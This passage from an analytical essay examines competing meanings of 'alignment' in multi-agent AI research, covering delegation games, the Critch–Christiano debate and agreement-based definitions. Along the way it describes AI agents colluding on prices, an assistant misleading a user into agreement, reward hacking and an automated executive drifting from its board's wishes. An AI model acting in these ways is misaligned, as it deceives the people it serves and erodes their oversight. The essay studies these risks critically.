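*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an odder case, in which a team of agents made a forecast by criticizing one another's views. The minority was right, but "alignment pressure" silenced it. The paper classifies this as one of MAST's communication failures, which fall under inter-agent misalignment. So too much "alignment" in the sense of consensus counts as "misalignment" in the sense of poor coordination. Both uses are defensible, but a reader who assumed a single meaning would find the classification confusing.

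*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers similar problems under a plainer term, "communication failures". It allows one failed run to have several labels, since causes can interact. That term is much less likely to make readers think of human values, but it wouldn't suit all of MAST's category, because an agent that acts against its own reasoning may have communicated well.

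### Does "cooperative" sound too good?

The opposite mistake would be to conclude that agents have good values because they work together smoothly. Nandi and Eliott (2025) argue in *Cooperation as a Black Box* that people first misread coordination as cooperation, and then misread cooperation as moral alignment. The second step is tempting because "cooperative" is a compliment when it describes a person. Researchers routinely apply the word to agents that only maximize a shared score, and nobody may have asked whether that score is morally acceptable.

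One of Nandi and Eliott's examples is a group of robots harvesting a field. The robots seem to be helping one another, but each may be following a fixed path that avoids the others. Another is a four-way stop, where self-driving cars could take turns by rule or adapt to one another and give way. Nandi and Eliott suggest that two experts could watch the same system and disagree about whether it is cooperating, much as people see either a rabbit or a duck in the same ambiguous drawing.

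Nandi and Eliott show convincingly that researchers define "cooperation" and "coordination" inconsistently. A 1993 paper treated agents as cooperative if they shared information or learned strategies, while later work reserved the word for agents with the same utility function. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, even a program that follows a fixed rule "cooperates" if it doesn't betray the other player. One textbook taxonomy classes cooperation as a type of coordination. The moral theory that Nandi and Eliott draw on does roughly the reverse, counting coordination for mutual advantage as one of seven types of cooperation. These inconsistencies make it harder to say when someone has mistaken one for the other, and Nandi and Eliott don't offer their own definitions.

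Nandi and Eliott give much less evidence that anyone draws the moral conclusion. The harvest robots and the four-way stop are hypothetical, and the paper reports no experiment, survey or documented case in which people trusted a system because it looked cooperative. It does cite research by Langer and colleagues, who found that terminology can bias how people judge algorithmic systems. That makes the mistake plausible, but the research concerned systems that make decisions, not teams of agents. Nandi and Eliott acknowledge that their work is conceptual and call for clearer terms before more experiments. According to their project page, *Misalignment Mosaic* (2025), they are now testing the framework on a multi-agent system and in a partnership between people and AI.

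## If every agent serves its own principal, do the principals do well together?

Two agents can each do exactly what their own principals want and still leave both principals worse off than if the agents had worked together. This can happen when couriers for rival dispatchers meet head-on in a single-lane alley. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, by Oliver Sourbut, Lewis Hammond and Harriet Wood of the University of Oxford, distinguishes harm caused by unfaithful agents from harm caused by agents working badly together.

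In a *delegation game*, several principals each have one agent, and only the agents act. The agents' combined choices produce an outcome, which each agent and each principal scores by their own standards. The agents' scores define the agents' game and determine what the agents do, while the principals' scores define the principals' game and determine how well the principals fare.

### Two cars and two passengers

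In the paper's main example, two self-driving cars each carry a passenger and choose between the Autobahn and a beachfront road. A car scores 6 points for the Autobahn and 2 for the beachfront, but if both cars choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's score by 3 on the Autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. The passengers have their own preferences about the roads.

| First car | Second car | Cars' scores | Cars' average | Passengers' scores | Passengers' average |
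|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn | Autobahn | 3, 3 | 3 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| Autobahn | Beachfront | 6, 2 | 4 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Beachfront | Autobahn | 2, 6 | 4 | 4, 6 | 5 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 1.5 |

By the cars' own scores, the Autobahn is always better. A car that takes it scores 3 instead of 2 if the other car also takes it, and 6 instead of 0 if the other car doesn't. Both cars therefore take the Autobahn and average 3. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

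They would average 4 if they split up, but the car on the beachfront would get 2 instead of 3, so neither has a reason to volunteer. They would need a deal, such as swapping roads every day. Sourbut and colleagues also define an "ideal" average, here 6, which the cars would get if both could have their favourite outcome at once. That is impossible because they can't both be alone on the Autobahn.

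The passengers have no such conflict. Both would most like the first car to take the beachfront and the second to take the Autobahn, which would give them 4 and 6, but they get 2 and 3 instead.

Teaching the cars to cooperate wouldn't reliably fix this. Cars that kept their own scores but agreed to split up would have no reason to prefer one arrangement over the other, so the passengers' average could be 5 or only 3. Giving each car its passenger's scores would help more. The first car would then never lose by choosing the beachfront, and the second would never lose by choosing the Autobahn, so they would probably reach the passengers' favourite outcome without an agreement. They could also settle on the opposite arrangement, with an average of 3, because neither car would gain by switching alone. Faithful agents solve most of the problem here, but only because these two passengers want compatible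 things.

### Four measures

The paper examines whether the players in such a game want similar things and how good they are at getting what they want. It assesses both for each agent separately and for the agents as a group, which gives four measures, each running from 0 to 1.

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | How similar are the agent's preferences to its principal's? | How close does the agent come to its best response to the others? |
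| Collective | How similar are the agents' preferences to one another? | How far do the agents rise above the worst equilibrium, towards their best possible average? |

Individual alignment is thus vertical and collective alignment horizontal. The formula for individual alignment is

individual alignment = 1 − ½ × (distance between the principal's and the agent's normalised scores)

The scores need normalising because different sets of numbers can describe the same preferences, and comparing the raw numbers would make those preferences look far apart. A car that scored the four outcomes 30, 60, 20 and 0 would make the same choices as one that scored them 3, 6, 2 and 0, and so would a car that added 100 to every score. Sourbut and colleagues therefore subtract a typical value from every score in a set and divide the results by their overall size. In their experiments, the typical value is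 the mean and the size is the square root of the sum of the squares. Identical preferences then have a distance of 0 and an alignment of 1, while opposite preferences have a distance of 2 and an alignment of 0.

The first car's scores have a mean of 2.75, and subtracting it leaves 0.25, 3.25, −0.75 and −2.75. Dividing these by their size, 4.33, gives 0.06, 0.75, −0.17 and −0.64. The same steps turn the passenger's 2, 3, 4 and 3 into −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 0. The distance between the two lists is about 1.53, so the first car's alignment is 0.24, compared with 0.90 for the second car.

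An agent whose preferences were unrelated to its principal's would score 0.29 on this distance measure, not 0 or 0.5. The first car is therefore slightly worse aligned with its passenger than a car with unrelated preferences would be.

Individual capability is the share of the available benefit that an agent obtains, given what the others do. If the other car is on the Autobahn, a car gets 3 by also picking the Autobahn and 2 by not doing so. Picking the Autobahn gives it a capability of 1, while tossing a coin gives it an expected score of 2.5 and a capability of 0.5. The measure uses the agent's own scores, so an agent can have a capability of 1 while pursuing something its principal dislikes.

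Collective alignment compares each agent with an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's total, and it gives more weight to agents with stronger preferences. It is 0.35 for the cars and 0.63 for the passengers, who have more in common.

Collective capability builds on the "price of anarchy", a measure in game theory of how much a group loses when its members act selfishly. For these cars, a score of 0 means that they average 3, as they do when both take the Autobahn, and a score of 1 means that they average 4. If they split up on half of their trips, they would average 3.5 and score 0.5. The score is the same whether they do this through promises, conversation or a rule of the road.

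Sourbut and colleagues prove that any one of the four measures can take any value while the other three stay the same. This follows from the definitions, since alignment depends on what the players want and capability depends on how well the agents play. We therefore can't infer one measure from another with certainty, but the proof doesn't show how often they diverge in practice.

### Perfect control, poor results

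A result called Lemma 2 concerns two agents that are perfectly aligned with their principals and perfectly capable as individuals. For any number *x* above zero, however small, there is a game in which such agents have only one equilibrium, and in that equilibrium the principals' average falls short of the best available by

(1 − *x*) × (ideal average − worst average)

The proof uses a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two farmers share a well, and each has an automatic pump that does exactly what its owner wants. Each farmer earns £95 if both pumps run lightly and £5 if both run heavily. If only one runs heavily, its owner earns £100 and the other farmer earns nothing.

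Each pump does better for its owner by running heavily, whatever the other does, since £100 is more than £95 and £5 is more than nothing. Each farmer therefore earns £5 when both could have earned £95. Each has lost £90 on a scale from £0 to £100, so *x* is 0.1. With payoffs of £99 and £1 instead of £95 and £5, each would lose £98.

Neither pump does anything wrong by its owner's standards, so making the pumps more faithful couldn't help, and neither could making each one better at serving its owner alone. The lemma proves that such games exist, but it doesn't show how often real principals face them.

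The farmers' interests conflict, but principals with almost identical interests can also do badly. Sourbut and colleagues show this with a version of the Traveller's Dilemma. In a common telling, an airline loses two identical suitcases and asks each owner to claim between £2 and £100, without conferring. It pays both owners the lower claim, but adds £2 for whoever made it and deducts £2 from the other. If both claim £100, each gets £100. But an owner who expects the other to claim £100 can get £101 by claiming £99, the other can then do better by claiming £98, and so on. The only equilibrium is for both to claim £2.

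The two payments never differ by more than £4, so the owners' interests become nearly identical as the top claim rises. But the equilibrium stays at £2, so the owners end up losing nearly all the money they could have received.

Small individual mistakes can also cause a large joint loss. Suppose two agents would earn £100 each by both choosing option A, but if one chooses option B, the other can earn at most £1. An agent that replies to B with B and earns 99p gets 99% of what it could have earned. Two such agents can keep choosing B and earn 99p each instead of £100, although both are almost perfectly capable by the individual measure.

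If the agents were perfect on both capability measures and perfectly aligned with their principals, the outcome would be Pareto-optimal for the principals, meaning that no other outcome would make one of them better off without making another worse off. It might still not give them the highest average. Suppose two agents choose jointly between a plan that gives their principals 2 and 10 and a plan that gives them 4 and 1. The first agent has its principal's preferences but expresses them on a scale ten times as large. The agents score the plans at 20 + 10 = 30 and 40 + 1 = 41, so they pick the second, and the principals' total is 5 instead of 12. Comparing one agent with one principal doesn't reveal this problem, because normalising removes the scale, but the scale matters when the agents add up their scores.

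The paper's main theorem combines these problems into an upper limit on how far the principals' average can fall short of its maximum. In words,

principals' shortfall ≤ effect of individual misalignment + effect of the agents' own shortfall + effect of unequal weighting

The three effects also depend on the size of everyone's scores. If all three effects are zero, the principals do as well as the game allows. Even if some effects are large, the principals may do well by luck, as the two passengers might when their cars split up.

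### Two agents with the same wrong goal

A small change to the cars can produce the opposite failure. Suppose a training mistake makes each car score one point for every car that takes the beachfront road. The cars now have identical goals, so their collective alignment is 1. Both take the beachfront road and get the highest possible score.

Neither passenger shares this goal. They get 3 and 0, an average of 1.5, which is the worst of the four outcomes for them as a pair.

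| The cars' goals | What the cars do | Passengers' average |
|---|---|---|
| Their own original scores, with no deal | Both take the Autobahn | 2.5 |
| Their own original scores, with a deal to split up | One takes each road | 3 or 5 |
| Their passengers' scores | First on the beachfront, second on the Autobahn | 5 (3 if they get stuck) |
| Shared goal of beachfront traffic | Both take the beachfront | 1.5 |

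The passengers were better off with cars that competed for the Autobahn than with cars that agreed. A test of whether the cars had the same goal would give the cars that agreed a perfect score. Measuring each car's alignment with its own passenger reveals the problem: when the cars agree, the first scores 0.50 and the second only 0.13.

### Experiments and simplifications

Sourbut and colleagues also tested the measures on randomly generated games. In the main experiment, they held three measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth. For each value of the fourth, they generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each. The principals' average rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games. Further tests used games with up to about 1,000 outcomes and held the other measures at values from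 0 to 1. The pattern remained, but the theorem's limit became less informative in larger games and when the other measures were low.

The games involved no real passengers or AI systems. They are a useful check on the mathematics, but they can't show whether alignment matters more than capability for, say, the assistants people use to arrange meetings.

In another experiment, the researchers tried to estimate the four measures from samples of play in 100 random games, the largest with 10,000 outcomes. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability. To judge how capable agents are, an observer has to know what else they could have achieved, and agents that always play the same way may never reveal this. The observer also has to see them act both alone and together. Even alignment would be harder to measure in practice, because the samples included everyone's scores, and nobody has such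 scores for a real person or chatbot.

The model assumes that each principal has exactly one agent and delegates everything to it. But a dispatcher may have two couriers, and one AI model may serve millions of people. Passengers can also tell a car to turn around, or phone each other and agree on who takes which road.

The farmers could change the game by phoning each other, and their agents might be able to do the same. The paper notes that agents that were better at cooperating wouldn't be in a true Prisoner's Dilemma. If the farmers' pumps could sign an enforceable contract to run lightly, each farmer would earn £95. Mathematics can describe the game with or without the contract, but it can't determine whether faithful agents would manage to write one.

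### Would faithful AI systems fix the problem themselves?

Christiano and another AI researcher, Andrew Critch, disagreed about this in 2020 and 2021. Their terms come from *ARCHES* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a report on how technical AI research could pay more attention to humanity's survival. *ARCHES* classifies delegation by the number of people and the number of AI systems involved. One person with one assistant is "single/single" delegation, the case Christiano's definition of intent alignment describes. A dispatcher with two robot couriers is single/multi, a family sharing one robot is multi/single, and the two passengers with their two cars are multi/multi.

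In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) argued that solving single/single alignment would do little by itself to keep humanity safe. If everyone had a powerful and obedient AI system, society could become too complicated for people to understand, and events could move too fast for them to supervise. Critch thought existing laws weren't developed enough to manage such an economy. In the comments, he added that increasing everyone's individual power doesn't automatically make society healthier, and might hasten its destruction. He wanted AI systems to both serve their users and fit into society, which would require them to be transparent and their benefits and fairness to be easy for others to see.

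The next year, Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* described how this might go wrong. In its "Production Web" story, companies adopt software that manages their staff and makes their decisions, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another faster and faster, while people receive cheap goods and generous retirement packages. Company boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need but machines don't, including farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

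Critch told versions of the Production Web story in which managers lose their jobs first, engineers lose theirs first, or banks automate themselves to keep up. All end the same way because competition drives the process no matter who takes which step. Critch compared this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person rejoins them, so it can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to keep one person away. Similarly, fixing one AI system or company might not stop the Production Web. Critch therefore recommended reducing competitive pressure and designing more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another, as well as giving each system better preferences.

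Christiano agreed that many important problems would remain even if every AI system were aligned, but he expected faithful systems to help solve them. In the comments on Critch's 2020 post, he pointed out that organizations such as firms and governments could also use single/single methods to get systems that serve them faithfully. Systems that represent individual people could deal with one another through markets or democracies, and AI could help people negotiate and draft agreements. Christiano wanted to improve existing institutions and make AI better at the tasks that help guide society. He considered this among the most important work there is, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to reform institutions.

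### Which premises decide it?

The dispute is partly about what counts as a faithful agent. Critch later described an automated chief executive that at first checks with its board before important decisions. The checks slow the company down, so the board tells the program to skip them, although the board wishes all companies would keep them. The program warns the board and then obeys. Critch called this program highly, though not perfectly, aligned, and blamed the result on the boards' failure to reach a deal with one another. Christiano called it misaligned, because a program that keeps its board content from day to day while drifting from what the board really wants is a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent.

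Both uses of "fidelity" are reasonable, but they lead to different conclusions. If fidelity means following current instructions, faithful agents can bring about terrible outcomes for their principals, as the farmers' pumps would. If it also covers what the principals want in the long run, a faithful program would keep telling its board where the company was heading and look for a way out. That version of fidelity includes some of the help with bargaining that Critch thought was missing, but it still doesn't guarantee a deal, as Christiano acknowledged.

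Another premise is that agents can make agreements that hold. The farmers' pumps could agree to run lightly, but each would serve its owner better by breaking the agreement, unless somebody could detect and punish this. AI might make monitoring easier or help write better contracts. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that people cannot safely leave the problem to AI systems, and that developers are in a better position to solve it than the more far-sighted systems that come after them. If early mistakes are irreversible, later systems that bargain well would come too late to help.

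Faithful agents may also be poor negotiators. During the debate over Critch's stories, another participant imagined two countries whose military AI systems honestly but wrongly advise their leaders to threaten automatic retaliation. Something triggers the retaliation, and the war moves too fast for anyone to stop, even though both systems were trying to do what their leaders wanted. The reply was that an AI system capable enough to run a war should also be able to forecast this danger and warn about it. That is plausible, but an agent can be faithful to its principal without being good at forecasting.

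The two sides also disagree about how far those who keep serving people would fall behind others who compete without restraint. Christiano thought the gap would be small. In his example, the average owner saves and reinvests 99% of their income, while one owner saves 95% and spends the rest on living well. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this owner's share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the share falls by only about a third. Critch worried less about this slow decline than about an early advantage for groups that want only to grow. Others might help these groups win by copying them or investing in them to keep up.

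Lemma 2 supports Critch's basic point that principals can still do badly as a group when each agent serves its own principal. It doesn't support the stronger claim that a catastrophe is likely, because it assumes that the rules of the game are fixed, and Christiano expects faithful agents to help change them. Even if he is right, agents that get better at making deals could use that skill against people outside the deal or against their own principals.

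## What do theories that define alignment as agreement prove?

Theories that define alignment as agreement prove how much communication agents need to reach agreement, or measure how far a group is from it. Some of these results also apply to intent fidelity, but only with an extra assumption about whose view the others have to match. Without that assumption, an AI that persuades people to want something else counts as just as aligned as one that does what they originally wanted.

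### Aumann's agreement theorem

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that ideal reasoners cannot "agree to disagree". Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* states the theorem for honest, rational agents with a common *prior*, meaning they assigned the same probabilities to everything before receiving any private information. If their opinions on a question are common knowledge (each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows this, and so on), those opinions must be equal.

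Suppose a van is safe to drive only if its brakes and its lights both work, and everyone knows that each has an independent 50% chance of working. The dispatcher checks the brakes, which work, and puts the chance that the van is safe at 50%. The courier checks the lights, which don't work, and puts it at 0%. When they exchange these numbers, the dispatcher realizes that the lights must be broken and also moves to 0%. If the lights had worked too, both would have started at 50%. Each would then have learned from the other's 50% that the part they hadn't checked worked, and both would have moved to 100%.

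Aaronson proved that two agents with a common prior can, with high probability, bring their estimates within ε (epsilon) of each other by exchanging only on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. The same paper covers larger groups.

### Nayebi's definition

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, extends this work to many objectives, drops the common prior, and defines AI alignment itself as a form of agreement. There are *M* objectives, such as honesty or privacy, and *N* agents, some human and some AI. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score from 0 to 1. The agents don't know the true state, so each has an expected score. They are aligned on an objective if, for every pair of agents,

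|first agent's expected score − second agent's expected score| ≤ ε

with a probability greater than 1 − δ (delta). Nayebi calls this ⟨*M*, *N*, ε, δ⟩-agreement.

The formula gives the same result if you swap the two agents. Suppose Alice's AI assistant could share her calendar with her colleagues. Alice expects this to score 0.2 for privacy, and the AI expects 0.9.

| | Alice | AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
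| At the start | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| The AI adopts Alice's view | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| They meet halfway | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Alice adopts the AI's view | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

All three endings meet the criterion perfectly. The last one may be harmless, or even helpful. Nayebi's ideal agents are honest and rational, so Alice would move to 0.9 only because she learned something relevant, such as that her colleagues would see when she was busy but not why. A real assistant could also get her to 0.9 by nagging or misleading her, and that would meet the criterion equally well.

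Every agent uses the same score for each state, so Alice and the AI can disagree about the facts but not about what matters. To represent a difference in values, one has to treat Alice's wishes as one of the facts. If the score measures how well an outcome suits Alice, and she already knows this exactly, then a rational Alice has nothing to learn and won't change her view. In that case, agreement means that the AI has learned what she wants. But the criterion doesn't include these assumptions about the score and Alice's knowledge.

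### How much communication agreement takes

Nayebi proves both *lower bounds*, which no method can beat in the worst case, and *upper bounds*, which a particular method is guaranteed to meet. The most important ones, leaving out constant factors, are:

| Result | Communication |
|---|---|
| Lower bound for any method | *M* × *N*² × log(1/ε) bits |
| Lower bound for one class of methods with gradual updating | *M* × *N*² × (*D*ν + log(1/ε)) bits |
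| Upper bound for ideal agents | *M* × *N*² × *D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(ε²δ²) messages |

Here *D* is the number of possible states and ν (nu) is how far apart the agents' priors are. Doubling the number of agents quadruples the first lower bound.

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, based the lower bound on agents who must agree on a sum of private numbers. A similar example shows where the logarithm comes from. If Alice and the AI each hold a secret number between 0 and 1, and the score is the average of the two, they must reveal their numbers precisely to agree closely. Halving ε takes roughly one more binary digit from each.

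In the proof of the upper bound, the agents keep announcing their expected scores. As long as some of them disagree, at least one agent learns something new within a number of messages proportional to *N*. Eventually a single prior would explain everyone's current beliefs. All the agents, including the humans, adopt it, and Aaronson's result then bounds how many more messages they need to reach agreement. No step gives Alice's prior more weight than the AI's. For two agents, one objective, 1,000 states, and ε and δ of 0.1, the formula gives 4,000 + 1,280,000 messages, before the constant factors. Nayebi shows that a bound of the same order holds if the agents can say only "high", "medium" or "low".

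These agents have unlimited computing power. For agents with limited power, who must estimate one another's beliefs by sampling, Nayebi's upper bound grows exponentially. In one example, two agents share a prior and need to agree only to within 0.5, but they must also be hard to tell apart from ideal reasoners. The estimated number of steps has about 19 trillion digits. Nayebi's procedure could take that long, but the estimate doesn't rule out a faster one.

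### Which results apply to serving Alice?

An AI can often serve Alice without agreeing with her, so a lower bound on what agreement requires is not always a lower bound on what service requires. Suppose Alice would rate a walk by the river at 0.9 and any other outing at 0.3 or less. An AI that expects her to rate the river walk at 0.6 and everything else below 0.3 will plan the right outing, even though its estimate for the walk is too far from her rating to meet the agreement criterion for ε = 0.1.

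Nayebi notes that agents don't always have to agree on expected scores. An objective can instead equal 1 for the best action and 0 for any other, so the agents need to agree only on what to do. This is closer to serving a principal, but people often hire an expert because they don't know what to do. A surgeon can treat a broken wrist well even if the patient has no opinion about how to set it.

In other cases the bound carries over. If Alice wants one of 32 equally likely thermostat settings and the AI has no other clue, it needs the answers to five yes-or-no questions to be sure of getting it right. Each further preference that only Alice can settle adds to the total, so the factor *M* can also apply to service. The factor *N*² usually doesn't apply. Alice and ten assistants make 55 pairs, but if the assistants can do their jobs without agreeing with one another, only the ten that include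 Alice matter to her. Nayebi has also said that people often don't care whether their AI systems are aligned with each other.

The upper bound is less useful for intent fidelity, because agents can agree without knowing enough to act well. Suppose the dispatcher and the courier each receive a slip that is red or blue at random. The parcel goes to Mill Street if the colours match and to Harbour Road if they don't. Each thinks there is a 50% chance that it goes to Mill Street, and neither learns anything from hearing the other's estimate. They agree perfectly from the start, but they will deliver to the wrong street half the time unless they show each other their slips.

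*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) proves a more general result of this kind. Its agents tell each other which action they expect to be best until they agree, and then somebody acts. The share of the possible reward that agreement guarantees shrinks exponentially with the amount of communication the problem needs.

Even a well-informed agreement doesn't determine what the AI does. The assistant could agree with Alice that sharing her calendar scores only 0.2 and then share it anyway.

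Nayebi also concludes that *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, is "globally inevitable" when there are many possible states and limited samples. The proof concerns agents whose priors differ only in very rare states. If a dangerous situation comes up once in a million samples, testers will probably need about a million samples to see it. The same limit applies to systems that serve their principals, since people can't use sampling to check what an AI does in situations that never come up. But this only limits what testers can verify, and the AI might still behave well in the rare case, or stop and ask.

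### Nayebi's answers to critics

People and AI systems don't reason perfectly, which is an obvious objection to results about ideal agents. Nayebi replies that the idealization is deliberate, because if alignment is hard for them, it can only be harder for real agents. That is plausible for agents who try to reason from the evidence. But poor reasoning can also make agreement easier, though less valuable. For example, ten agents who simply copy an eleventh agree as soon as they hear its answer.

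Another critic suggested that an AI might learn most human values from its training text and then need only a short pointer to them. Nayebi answered that the AI still has to resolve the same ambiguity during training, so the bound applies wherever the information comes from. The critic accepted this but pointed out that training already supplies around 10¹⁵ bits, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others. So the bound may be correct but not a serious obstacle. Nayebi's advice to pick a small set of widely accepted objectives makes most sense for preferences that an AI couldn't easily have learned in advance.

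The earlier version of the paper also responds to the worry about Alice changing her mind by saying that the AI aligns to what the human "already internally prefers". For the reason given above, this works if Alice's preferences are settled and she knows them. It doesn't help if she is still making up her mind, which is when an assistant has the most influence over her. Nayebi also calls the resulting safety "relative". An AI that agrees with a malicious user would be aligned with that user, as it would under Christiano's definition.

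Nayebi states the definition of alignment openly, so the theorems involve no equivocation, but Nayebi is less careful with the conclusions. In a January 2026 talk on the paper, Nayebi asked how to get AI systems to "act in accordance with our values" and then presented the agreement framework as a way to study this. Nayebi opened with the same question in June, at an event about Aumann's theorem. The paper concludes that "alignment is tractable in principle", provided that people limit the objectives and exploit the structure of the task. The upper bound supports this if "alignment" means agreement. Using the conclusion to answer the question in the talks is an equivocation unless one adds that Alice's preferences stay fixed and that the AI acts on them. LessWrong's *⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agreement*, a short definition that Nayebi edited, is less likely to mislead because it describes the framework as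 a generalization of Aumann's theorem and doesn't mention acting on anyone's values.

Other mathematical definitions do have a direction, but not always the one that service requires. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) defines an "alignment rate" as the rate at which an AI must communicate to a less capable human to keep errors below a set level. A human could understand an AI perfectly while it did something they didn't want. Information about what people want has to flow from them to the AI, as it does when people train a chatbot by choosing the better of two answers. The paper notes that each such choice conveys at most one bit.

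### Misalignment as conflict between goals

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, measure the opposite of agreement. They adapted a formula that one of them, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, had published with two other researchers in 2017 to measure how controversial a topic is among a group of people. In its simplest form, misalignment is the probability that two randomly chosen members of a population, human or AI, have conflicting goals. If there are only two goals and nobody can achieve both,

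misalignment = 2 × (number with the first goal) × (number with the second goal) / (*n* × (*n* − 1))

where *n* is the size of the population.

Suppose the owner of a delivery firm wants parcels delivered unopened. The firm has nine AI agents, and those that don't share the owner's goal want to open the parcels and resell the contents.

| AI agents that share the owner's goal | Misalignment |
|---|---|
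| 9 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0.20 |

The misalignment score is lower when all nine agents defy the owner than when only three do, because the nine agree with one another. If the owner gives in and joins them, the score falls to 0, which Kierans and colleagues call "perfect alignment". A population whose members all share a harmful goal therefore gets the best possible score.

The score depends on who is counted. It rises from 0 to 0.53 if the population includes the corrupted firm's ten customers, who all want their parcels. Calculating it for the owner and one AI agent at a time would give 0 for each loyal agent and 1 for each disloyal one. The formula can detect disloyalty if someone chooses the right pairs, but it can't show who gave in when a conflict ends.

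Kierans and colleagues have good reasons for counting everyone. They object that researchers often treat misalignment as a single yes-or-no property of an AI system, or treat humanity as having a single goal. People have conflicting goals even without AI, and an AI may be aligned with somebody's adversary instead of its owner. Two parties can also agree on one subject and disagree on another, so Kierans and colleagues calculate a separate score for each "problem area". Their formula could give some members more weight, but they advise against this because they want to align AI more fairly. Fairness is a strong reason to count people equally, but a weaker reason to count AI agents equally with people, since a firm can make as many copies of an agent as it likes.

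The full formula accounts for partial conflict and for how much each party cares. It multiplies each pair's degree of conflict, from 0 to 1, by the square root of the product of the two parties' weights, then averages the results across all pairs.

Kierans and colleagues apply this to a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommendation system. When the customer orders groceries, all three have fairly compatible goals, and the misalignment score is 0.09. When the system tempts the customer with clearance household goods late at night, the score is 0.42. These scores match intuition largely because Kierans and colleagues chose the inputs. For household goods, they set the conflict between customer and system at 0.9 and the customer's weight for avoiding impulse purchases at 0.6. If the system wore the customer down until that weight was 0, the score would drop from 0.42 to 0.08, although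 the customer would be no better served.

The other case study involves a self-driving car that unexpectedly meets a pedestrian. Kierans and colleagues use eight problem areas, such as hitting the pedestrian, running a red light and blocking the road. Both parties want to avoid all eight, but the simulation assumes that they conflict over how to do so. In a population of 1,000 cars and pedestrians, misalignment stayed low almost throughout, even with conflict at its maximum, because the parties gave most of the areas little weight. With equal numbers of cars and pedestrians, the published weights give a score of about 0.11 overall and 0.35 for hitting the pedestrian alone. Averaging across areas can therefore hide misalignment in the area that matters most. But a symmetric measure of conflict suits this case better than it would suit the car and its passenger, because the pedestrian isn't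 the car's principal.

Kierans and colleagues define their measure explicitly and list its assumptions, including that conflict is symmetric and that their model leaves out hierarchy and power. But they also suggest that policymakers could require new AI models to reach certain "alignment scores". A regulator who read only that suggestion might assume that a high score means a model serves its users well. A developer could then raise a model's score by changing what users want, or by adding agents that agree with one another.

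### Alignment as a social process

*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) begins with two contrasting uses of "alignment". Researchers on multi-agent systems use it for matching individual agents' objectives with the group's, while AI alignment researchers use it for making systems follow human intentions and values. The paper then distinguishes three kinds: objective alignment, alignment with human values, and "preferential" alignment with what particular users want.

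In their example, AI agents for a charity, two governments and a logistics company have to deliver medical aid after an earthquake. All four agents want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go to those in greatest need, each government wants its own citizens to come first, and the company wants to keep costs down. The agents could agree on a delivery plan that violates some of these preferences or treats the victims unfairly.

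Carichon and colleagues claim that working in a group can make agents depart from what people want, even if each agent would behave well alone. They support this mainly with research on humans. People in groups may defer to a confident leader, adopt more extreme views after a discussion, or feel less responsible for what the group does. The most direct evidence about AI that they cite is a 2024 study by Fish and colleagues, in which pricing agents based on language models set prices above competitive levels without being told to collude. This harmed customers, but the agents' principals were the sellers, who may have welcomed the higher prices.

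So the causal claim is plausible, but the paper doesn't establish how often AI agents behave like this. Carichon and colleagues leave open whether such problems come mainly from how agents interact with one another or with their users, but they call new risks inevitable. An experiment could give the same agent the same user and task, alone and in a group, and compare how often it did what the user wanted.

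The claim that interaction between agents can reduce intent fidelity or value alignment doesn't require redefining alignment, and it is easiest to test if the cause and the effect have different names. Carichon and colleagues nevertheless propose a combined concept, "holistic alignment". An agent has it if its objectives align with other agents' objectives to achieve specific tasks, it respects the plurality of users' preferences and values, and it ensures humanity's well-being.

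Under this definition, agents that merely fail to coordinate are misaligned, so the claim that multi-agent systems create new kinds of misalignment is partly true by definition. The definition also has trouble with justified refusals. Suppose the other three agents agree to distribute medicine by nationality and the charity's agent refuses. It is doing what the charity wants, but its objectives don't match the others'. One could reply that the shared task is delivering aid effectively and that the charity's agent is still committed to that, but then somebody has to decide what counts as the task, and the agents' principals disagree about that.

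The paper also uses "objective alignment" in two senses. In one place it means that agents complete their assigned tasks, and in another that their objectives match those of other agents. Two agents bidding against each other in an auction may meet the first definition but not the second, because both may be doing their assigned tasks faithfully even though their objectives conflict.

That ambiguity is a flaw, but Carichon and colleagues don't equivocate in their main argument, because they name the different kinds of alignment and warn that one can undermine another. Misreading is more likely when others build on their recommendations, which are to treat the kinds of alignment as a single joint problem and to develop metrics for holistic alignment. Studying the kinds together makes sense if they affect one another. Combining them into one number would be a mistake, because agents could then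 make up for ignoring their users by working together smoothly. Carichon and colleagues also write that values and preferences are negotiated through interaction. They presumably don't mean that an assistant may bargain over what its user wants, since they worry about agents slowly eroding people's autonomy. But someone who read only the slogan that alignment is "a dynamic and social process" could take it that way.

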